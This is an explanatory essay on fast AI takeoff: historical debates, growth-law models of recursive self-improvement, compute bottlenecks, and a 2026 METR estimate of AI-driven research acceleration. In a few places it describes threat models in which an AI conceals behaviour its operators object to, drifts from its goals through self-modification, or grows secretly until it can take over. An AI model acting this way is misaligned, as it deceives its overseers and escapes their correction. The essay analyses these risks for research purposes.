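# Fast AI takeoff, and whether human understanding can limit its speed

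## What a fast takeoff is and where human understanding comes in

In a fast takeoff, or FOOM, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence within months, weeks or less. Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. In a slow takeoff, the same change takes years, and AI has large, visible effects on the world before it far exceeds people.

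Most accounts of a fast takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. In the strong case, called an intelligence explosion, progress keeps speeding up for many rounds. In the weak case, each round yields less than the one before, and the process gradually stops.

People are part of that loop too. They choose experiments, read results and decide what to train and release, which takes time. If the loop depends on people understanding its results, it cannot run much faster than they can understand them. Otherwise, its speed is limited by something else, such as computing power or slow experiments.

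### Good's argument

The idea of a fast takeoff is older than the term. In *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, Muehlhauser (2012) lists Alan Turing's 1951 remark that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". I. J. Good, a statistician on Turing's wartime codebreaking team, proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965).

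I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people could, the better machine could design one better still, and people would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

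Most of this argument is hard to fault, but it includes no timescale. A machine that can design a better machine might take ten minutes or ten years to do so, and the new machine might be 50% better or only slightly better. An intelligence explosion requires the gains to stay large round after round, and the definition doesn't guarantee that.

Good thought that people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to design the first ultraintelligent machine. As a start, Good proposed a theory of how the brain holds meaning and memory. On this view, people have to understand thinking before the explosion begins, but the argument needs no further contribution from them after that, because machines do the designing.

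### One project against the world

In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated fast takeoff on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts and includes a transcript of their live debate in 2011.

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools improve one another. UberTool keeps its improvements to itself, uses them to build still better tools, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Although Engelbart saw what few others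 did, he lost most of the project's funding in the early 1970s. The tools had not made his team radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that good tools take thousands of small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison left out the main difference, which is that an AI could redesign itself. In nearly all of history, whatever did the improving stayed fixed while its products got better. Cats did nothing to speed up the evolution that produced them, and scientists build on earlier science with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. He argued that a weak AI would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain, but that above some threshold each gain would feed the next and the system would improve very quickly.

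Hanson did not find the growth argument persuasive. He argued that dozens of factors normally speed one another up at once, but diminishing returns weaken these effects, and the usual result is steady exponential growth with rare jumps. He also argued that the ability to change its own design would not by itself give an AI the wisdom to change it well.

Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's view as a single AI growing from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world in roughly a week, which Hanson put at more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky corrected this, saying the AI would take some years to reach a critical point, then grow by perhaps two to six orders of magnitude before it could build molecular nanotechnology, and then grow further. A day later Yudkowsky wrote that the argument would hold just as well if the FOOM lasted two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became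 visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of.

The two disagreed less about timing than about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others, and they debated that question again in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger share of the world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky defended a scenario that someone else had named "a brain in a box in a basement", in which a small team adds a few deep insights to what others have published and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Yudkowsky said that AI projects at the time were more like species than trading partners, because each wrote its own code and borrowed little.

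Hanson argued from history that ideas leak, and that they had leaked more with each transition. The first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, who had little way to copy them. Farming spread about half by farmers taking territory and half by their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained something from being early to the Industrial Revolution but did not take over the world. Hanson still granted that the basement scenario had a small chance of being right, and was glad that some people were working on it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a later description of what Hanson doubts: a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, finds one big innovation in software architecture and grows from there. Such a team might be enough if progress comes in a few large insights, but if it comes in thousands of small ones, the team would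 need the rest of the world's work as well.

### Clock time, concentration and growth

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom added the timescales that Good had left out. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, the rise from human-level AI to superintelligence is fast if it takes minutes to days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The speed determines which responses are feasible. A fast takeoff, for example, would leave too little time to pass a law.

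Bostrom also named the crossover, the point past which the system's own work drives most of its further improvement. The guide shows how far an ordinary company is from that point. Suppose Google makes web search ten percent faster, and its staff spend half a percent of their working time searching. The faster search then speeds up Google's own work by only 0.05 percent, which is a very weak feedback loop.

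Bostrom's end points are vague. "Human-level" could mean as capable as an average engineer or a whole research staff, and "superintelligence" could mean far beyond what people could do in 2014 or far beyond what people and rival AI systems can do by the time it arrives. His labels also differ from common use. He would call a three-month rise moderate, though many people who worry about FOOM would call it fast.

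In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines a slow takeoff by economic growth rather than by end points. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year. At 3 percent, doubling takes about 23 years, so even a slow takeoff would bring faster world growth than anyone has lived through. Christiano expected the move from very powerful AI to incredibly powerful AI to take years, not decades.

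The argument for expecting a slow takeoff is that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, since that is easier, and the slightly worse one would already change the world nearly as much. Christiano counted nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to this pattern in the history of technology. The gap between chimpanzees and humans is an apparent counterexample from biology, since a modest change in brains led to an enormous change in what the animals could do. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will select AI for it. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

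In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky went through the essay passage by passage. He argued that economic output may not reflect AI progress at all until the end. People can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes to bureaucracy, so better AI won't necessarily increase growth. He mainly expected growth to stay around 5 percent until an AI killed everyone. He also denied that having nearly all the technology brings nearly all the effect. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. This example supports the idea of sudden jumps, but a system built mostly from standard parts fits awkwardly with Yudkowsky's 2011 picture of AI projects as separate species.

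Steady progress can still be very quick. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to skiing down Mount Everest, where the height changes only slightly from one millimetre to the next but the descent is still dangerous. In the model it discusses, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI takes about three years to go from 20 percent of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them, and becomes significantly superhuman within a year after that.

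These definitions can disagree about the same future. Suppose AI goes from human level to far beyond it in eighteen months. Five firms get there within weeks of one another, and regulation keeps most of the technology out of use until the end, so world output grows at 4 percent a year and then doubles in one year. Bostrom's definition, which is based on duration, makes this a moderate takeoff. Hanson would win on the Jane Street motion because no first mover dominates. By Christiano's test it is a fast takeoff, because output did not double over a four-year period before it doubled in one year.

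The amount of time a takeoff takes matters most for human understanding, because the pace at which people read and check work does not depend on how many firms are competing or how fast growth is. Concentration also matters, though less, because a single secret project has fewer people available to understand its work than an open field has.

### What "AI learning speed" can mean

People who say that AI learns too fast for anyone to follow may mean any of several speeds, and human understanding relates to each one differently.

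A single model can train quickly without a takeoff occurring. AlphaZero, a later relative of AlphaGo, surpassed human chess players by playing against itself. Nobody had to understand its games, because the rules of chess determine who won. The result of a chess game is a verifiable reward, which is a training signal that a program can compute without human judgment. Passed software tests and machine-checked proofs are other examples. AlphaZero's training was not a takeoff, however fast it was, because AlphaZero did not go on to design its own successor.

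The speed of a takeoff depends on generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. Besides training, each round includes designing the next system, running experiments, testing the result and deciding to go ahead. Suppose training takes six weeks and everything else takes twenty. Halving the training time would shorten the generation from twenty-six weeks to twenty-three. If human reading and approval take up most of the twenty weeks, they are the main limit on speed, and generations could become much shorter if AI systems took over that work too.

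Another kind of speed is how fast a whole research field produces results. This is the main concern of the research organisation Forethought, which argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI that accelerates research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years, and would force consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession. A field can speed up in this way even if no model improves, because more copies of the same model are at work, and the field's human researchers would still fall behind.

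### Two ways understanding could limit the pace

Human comprehension, in the sense that matters for a takeoff, means that a responsible person can explain what was built, how it behaves and why it was accepted. The person may have used AI to learn these things, but must be able to explain them without its help.

The need for understanding could slow AI progress in two ways. There could be an unplanned limit, where the work cannot continue until somebody understands the last step. There could also be an imposed limit, where a company, a government or an agreement between them forbids continuing without that understanding. Evidence can settle whether the unplanned limit exists, because that depends on how research works. Companies and governments would have to choose whether to impose a limit.

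The older debate supports the unplanned limit less than it first seems to. Good thought that people must understand thinking before they can build the first ultraintelligent machine. Hanson stressed wisdom and thousands of small insights, but these need not come from humans. Yudkowsky expected an AI to be improving itself strongly by the time it could write its own textbooks on AI theory, if not well before, and at that stage the AI does the understanding. In his default FOOM, the researchers had only shallow insight into what they had built. *Superintelligence 6* credits the writer Kevin Kelly with the objection that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much because slower processes will hold it back. That may well be right, but an AI could wait for a slow experiment to finish without any person following its work.

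The two limits also interact. A rule requiring people to understand the research would slow it very little if research already stalls whenever they stop understanding it, but the rule is also least needed in that case. If research can continue without their understanding, the rule would slow it considerably, and anyone who follows it would have to worry about those who don't.

The main reason to want such a rule is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers can often measure capability without understanding it, by checking whether the program passes its tests. Alignment is harder to judge from results. In Yudkowsky's default case, the AI makes haphazard changes to itself that improve it overall but may shift its goals, and testing is not enough to guarantee that it kept the right ones. In a sharper version of the worry, from Yudkowsky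 and Christiano, an AI that has partly worked out what its operators object to will avoid doing those things in front of them, and the operators will probably be delighted with how well it behaves.

Researchers try in several ways to learn more about AI systems than their behaviour reveals. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs. Researchers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer, though this may not match the process that produces the answer. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot fully judge unaided, for instance by using other AI systems to help.

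All of this is slow work for people, and many plans now hand much of it to AI assistants. This automated alignment research would speed up along with everything else in a takeoff. But somebody has to decide whether to trust what the assistants produce, and the assistants may have the same flaws they are supposed to find. People could read and debate a fair amount of that work if the takeoff lasted three years, but if it lasted three weeks, they would have to accept most of the work unread or stop development.

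## How AI that improves AI could accelerate

A takeoff could last three weeks or three years, depending on whether each round of self-improvement is quicker or slower than the one before.

Suppose a company runs copies of its best model as researchers on a fixed number of chips, because chip factories take years to build. The copies find better algorithms that let the same chips do twice as much research. The company switches to the improved system and starts the next round with double the research labour, without hiring anyone or buying hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls the runaway version of this process by its usual name, a software intelligence explosion.

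Double the labour doesn't guarantee a faster second round, because the next improvement may be more than twice as hard to find. Bostrom put the two effects into a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6* gives as:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort spent on making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Once AI supplies the effort, each improvement increases optimization power. It probably increases recalcitrance too, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. The ratio of the two is more a way of organising the argument than a theory, because neither quantity has a unit.

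Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called the central unknown "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more thinking an AI gains by using its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. If the return is below one, the process fizzles out. This would happen if most problems needed exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so that a million copies of a genius achieved only slightly more than a single genius would. A return barely above one gives roughly ordinary economic growth, with AI gradually raising the rate. Yudkowsky argued for a return far above one on the grounds that an AI could redesign itself, a point he had also made in the debate with Hanson, and that human brains improved without exponentially growing evolutionary effort.

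Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released at the moment of fission, had given the same 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. He didn't mean this as an argument by analogy, but it shows the difference between the return on each round and the time each round takes, which are easy to confuse.

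### The growth law

The standard way to model the loop is a single equation:

dC/dt = k·C^p

C is software capability, here meaning how much research a fixed set of chips can do. The left side is how fast C is growing, k sets the overall pace, and p describes how strongly that growth depends on current capability.

If p equals 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If p is below 1, capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. At p = 0, for instance, capability rises by the same amount every month. If p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Capability then passes every finite level before a fixed date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote. Mathematicians call this a singularity.

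The philosopher Toby Ord is unsure whether anyone in the field expects a real system to reach the vertical asymptote that some growth equations have. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who use these equations expect them to fail at some point before the asymptote. The equations could still describe a large part of the growth better than an exponential does.

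Researchers can't measure p directly, so they usually estimate a related number, r, which is the number of times software capability doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

Suppose r is 1.5 and the first doubling of capability takes 4 months. Each further doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before (about 1.59 times), but the AI workforce has also doubled, so it takes only about 0.79 times as long. The second doubling therefore takes about 3.2 months, the third about 2.5, and so on. The total time never passes about 19 months, however many doublings there are. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs about 2.7 times as much research as the last, while the workforce only doubles, so each takes about 1.35 times as long.

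| r | p | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 4, 5.4, 7.2, 9.8 | about 18 years |
| 1 | 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 40 months |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 4, 3.2, 2.5, 2 | about 17 months |

Ten doublings are roughly a thousandfold improvement. A modest-looking change in r lengthens the time they take from under a year and a half to nearly two decades.

These figures assume that twice as many researchers get twice as much done, but in practice researchers duplicate some of one another's work. If doubling the workforce raised output by only 41 percent, the threshold would still be r = 1, but at r = 1.5 the doublings would converge at about 37 months instead of 19. So r determines whether progress speeds up, and duplication affects how quickly.

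### Do ideas get harder to find too quickly?

A long-standing objection to the loop is that research has diminishing returns. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, illustrates this with a factory that spends $10 million a year on production. Its owner pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 percent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than sixteen years to pay for itself. The factory has a feedback loop, since profits fund research and research raises profits, but each dollar spent on research adds only six cents a year to profits. Education has a similar loop, because teachers teach the next generation of teachers, but this hasn't led to runaway improvement.

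AI research has used up some easy gains. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions removing duplicate text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which can only be discovered once.

People who expect a software explosion accept all this, and r already includes it. If r is 1.5, ideas get steadily harder to find, but the AI workforce grows fast enough to more than make up for it. The disagreement is therefore about the value of r, which is hard to measure.

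The cleanest data come from chess. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each change improves its play. The paper converted these gains into equivalent computing time and measured effort by the number of tests on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could easily be above the threshold of 1. The central estimates for computer vision and three other areas of software were above 1, but again the difference was not statistically significant. Each of those four estimates relied on a single average growth rate for progress. For the whole US economy, r seems to be around 0.3.

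Forethought is more confident. It finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the number of researchers has grown. Other published central estimates for software mostly lie between 0.8 and 2, so r may well be above 1, but a value of 1 or less wouldn't be surprising.

The historical figures may be too high, because past software progress happened while hardware was also improving quickly, and better hardware lets people try more ambitious algorithms. A software explosion assumes that hardware stands still, and Epoch AI warns that software might improve more slowly in that case.

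An r below 1 wouldn't make the transition gradual. Forethought argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would jump before it slowed down. Ord similarly points out that if AI only made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, even though the curve would keep its shape.

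### Generation time

The growth law assumes that improvements feed back instantly, but in real loops they feed back in steps. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two were thirty metres apart, sound would take about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume would rise in steps. In AI research the steps can last months, because a better training method helps little until somebody has trained a model with it.

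Ord therefore models the loop as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time. If every round takes the same time, growth cannot have a vertical asymptote, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount, however large. The same holds if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Suppose again that r is 1.5 and capability doubles in the first 4 months, but that every generation lasts 4 months and gains arrive only when a generation ends. Capability then grows by a factor of 2 in the first round, 2.3 in the second, 2.8 in the third, 3.7 in the fourth, 5.5 in the fifth and about 10 in the sixth. It reaches about 250 times its starting level after 20 months and about 2,600 times after 24. The smooth version of this case would have hit its asymptote at 19 months. Although the stepped version has no asymptote, it still outpaces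 any exponential because its growth factor keeps rising.

Growth in capability has an asymptote only if generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit over the generations, though the size of each gain barely matters. In a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, AIs take over the job of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and all the doublings together take four years.

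Ord's more extreme pair of cases shows how sharp the boundary is. If the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long, and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote even if the gains per round are enormous. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first, the total is finite, and tiny, shrinking gains are enough to produce an asymptote. But that total is about a hundred times the length of the first round, so if the first round took six months, the asymptote would come after roughly fifty years. We can therefore infer little from the existence of an asymptote about how soon it would arrive.

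Doubling time can't replace generation time here. In the stepped example, the doubling time falls from 4 months to about 1.2 months by the sixth round, while the generation time stays the same. Someone who tracked only doubling time might wrongly think an asymptote was near.

How far generation time could fall depends on the loop. An AI agent can rewrite the software wrapped around it in seconds, while redesigning the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the very fast loops to run out of gains soon if nothing else changes, and thinks the slower ones will each reach some minimum time. Human review takes up part of the generation time.

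On that view, progress in an explosion would first follow the exponential that human researchers produce. As AI takes over more of the work, generation time falls toward the minimum for machines, and growth accelerates. Growth then settles into a much faster exponential and eventually levels off as the system nears some ceiling. Ord doesn't offer this as reassurance, and growth could still be very fast. If the minimum were one week and capability doubled every week, it would double 52 times in a year.

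The theory also implies that no finite set of measurements can show whether growth will reach an asymptote, because later rounds can make up for weak early ones or fail to continue strong ones. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, fitting the standard growth law would give p above 1 and predict an asymptote. But Ord points out that if the pattern continued, growth would be faster than any exponential and still never reach an asymptote. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which would at least show whether the time per round was falling.

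### Efficiency and capability

In the models so far, C is the amount of research that a set of chips can do. These models therefore describe explosive growth in research labour, which is different from superintelligence. Ord notes that even unlimited computing power might leave an AI weak in areas with no clear way to score its answers.

Tadepalli, writing in October 2026, raises a related objection to the standard models, which imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, the researcher who led OpenAI's original GPT models. That seems wrong for people and may be wrong for AI. He therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the research output that a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks.

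The tasks are complements, so doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, inputs replace each other easily, and below 1, each is worth much less without the other. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61.

If AI becomes more efficient but the share of tasks it automates stays the same, the tasks that still need people limit research capacity. Even with infinite computing power, capacity could reach only about 6 times what the human staff could do alone if half the tasks were automated, and about 370 times if 90 percent were. Any task that a company kept for people on principle, such as approving results, would also count toward the human share.

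If AI becomes more capable but nothing else improves, a company can use its AI workers on more tasks, but it can't run more of them, because its stock of chips is fixed. For example, a company with 1,000 human researchers and enough computing power for the equivalent of 1,000 more never has more than 2,000 researchers' worth of capacity, however many tasks AI learns to do.

The slower margin therefore limits the speed of progress in the long run, and an explosion requires both margins to exceed the threshold. Each has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli combines estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has been falling, then divides by the growth in research staff. This gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent range from 0.45 to 2.52.

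Capability returns are harder to estimate, because no public list of AI research tasks shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the evaluation nonprofit METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes a little under half of that growth to software. He also assumes that tasks become rarer in a regular pattern as they get longer, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. This puts capability returns at 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. The assumption about long tasks is based on just 96 of them, and applying it to everything an AI laboratory does is a large extrapolation.

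Tadepalli drew the model's uncertain inputs at random many times, and an explosion occurred in 49 percent of cases. He says this isn't a probability. It depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, and some of them are very wide. Estimates of efficiency progress, the input that matters most, differ by a factor of about ten. At the central estimate, cutting efficiency returns by only 6 percent would prevent an explosion in the model.

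The finding that efficiency is the slower margin looks sturdier, since it held in 80 percent of the draws. It is a little surprising, because public attention goes mostly to what new models can do rather than how cheaply they do it. But Tadepalli also counts it as efficiency when an AI gets better at a task it could already do. So an AI with far better judgement than any person about which experiments to run would appear in his model only as a cheaper worker, though other forecasters see such judgement as a main driver of an explosion.

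### Computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the computing power that experiments use. Many sceptics think a shortage of it will stall the loop. AI workers can produce huge numbers of ideas, but testing them requires training models, and the number of chips is fixed. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes many virtual researchers who can't test most of their ideas.

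Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, framed this as a question about the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power. If it is above 1, extra thinking can replace missing experiments, and the outcome depends on r as before. If it is below 1, the fixed supply of chips caps useful research effort, and an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI's help, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

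The estimates of the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers use data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. On a simple reading, the two are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. But the models that the companies were trying to improve also grew enormously. If an experiment is only useful when it is close to the size of the best current model, experiments became more expensive. Counting experiments this way gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

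Neither figure is very reliable, partly because there were only 27 data points. The companies don't publish how much computing power goes to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what went to training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that this practically fixes the number of large experiments in advance, so the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. If the estimate of 2.58 were right, taking the size of the largest models into account shouldn't have changed it, but doing so changed it completely.

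Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. This holds for experiments at a fixed level of capability, but it doesn't obviously hold near the frontier, because the same algorithms also improve the best model. If a full-sized training run takes a third of the company's chips for two months, it will still take that much after the algorithms improve, but it will produce a better model.

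The dispute depends on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If researchers can learn what they need from runs a thousandth of the size, they can do a thousand times as many. That would be a one-time gain, so to keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs or at choosing which runs are worth doing. Far more capable researchers might manage this, but there is no good evidence yet on how much these skills could improve.

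The length of the largest training runs raises a similar problem, since it adds months to every generation. Companies could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, and Forethought thinks this could keep progress accelerating. Ord expects the runs to reach some minimum length. Until then, a company that uses a gain to shorten a run can't also use it to make the model more capable.

This seems the most serious of the objections, and the studies that put r around 1 mostly assume it doesn't apply. But it would slow the process more than end it. Companies keep buying chips, and Epoch AI notes that growth from software and hardware together can accelerate under much weaker conditions than growth from software alone. A takeoff that has to wait for new chips would probably take years.

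### The complexity brake

One objection is that science slows down as understanding deepens. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist, made this argument in 2011. In their account, quoted in the blog post *The Complexity Brake*, researchers need "more and more specialized knowledge" and ever more complicated theories to describe natural systems. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake and thought it applied above all to the study of human cognition.

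AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines the argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To get the software, people must understand the brain in detail, copy it, or build something equivalent from scratch. According to this argument, detailed understanding was unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously.

Cannon (2011) replied within days, in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, that people can model and simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon had brain scanning in mind, whereas developers ended up training large networks on data. But he was right that they could go ahead without a theory of cognition, so the original brake has not stopped them from building capable AI.

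A newer version is about AI research itself. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 newsletter essay, argues that AI systems are becoming more complicated as developers add search, memory and code execution to the model, and that each change to these systems has a smaller effect. It also describes research as untidy work in which people look through data, build up intuitions and launch expensive runs on a hunch. One team found that a small set of training examples for following instructions also improved a model's mathematics, which the team hadn't been aiming to do. AI that tries many small changes and keeps whatever raises a score might miss discoveries like that.

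This is a reasonable account of why automating AI research could take longer than automating programming, but it is a weaker argument for a permanent limit. Complexity that makes every gain harder to find lowers r, and intuition that AI can't acquire leaves some tasks for humans to do. The equations already include both effects. Messy work doesn't by itself imply either one, since AI systems doing research may develop their own intuitions. These difficulties would slow AI to a human pace only if people had to understand each step before anyone could take the next.

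## How fast AI research is accelerating in 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, probably improved its AI about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as it had over the previous year and a half. Anthropic gave METR's staff access to much of its internal research data for the assessment. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative.

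### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The data covered unreleased models as well as public ones, but METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

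The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3, and it limits the claim to tasks with clear criteria for success.

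The result depends a good deal on how METR analyses the scores. Other reasonable choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

It also matters whether the scores show a steeper trend or a single jump. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model family above its previous largest, Opus. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that the public models alone could show one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The unreleased models rule that out, and adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change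 of slope, and got 1.63 or 1.69 depending on when the new slope began. Most ways of drawing the line therefore show acceleration, but its estimated size depends on which one is used.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, that would mean AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven interviewed researchers quoted in the report mentioned hiring as a cause, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another favoured a different non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

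Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own findings depended on that material. Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR says much of it was open to several interpretations.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's research would face such a bottleneck if it could not continue without people understanding each result, so the finding is weak evidence against an unplanned limit taking hold soon. The evidence is weak because Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, and readers can't tell how closely METR examined human review.

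### What a doubling implies for researchers

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

Capability grows through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each normally supplies half of the growth. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast, because they must supply their usual half plus all the extra growth. If algorithms normally supply two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it.

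Better algorithms in turn require both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, with equal weight on each:

rate of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If compute for experiments follows its earlier trend, improving algorithms 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly guesses that, after several months of this faster progress, AI now multiplies labour by about ten. This means each researcher does ten days' work in a day, which is worth more than a staff ten times as large, because larger teams duplicate work and have to coordinate. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

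The square root in this formula assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1, but Whitfill and Wu's estimates ranged from about zero to 2.58. If extra labour replaces missing experiments less easily than Cotra assumes, a tenfold speed-up would not be enough to double progress, and at an elasticity of zero no speed-up would be enough. If AI caused most of the acceleration, METR's estimate is therefore some evidence against the most pessimistic view of the experiment bottleneck.

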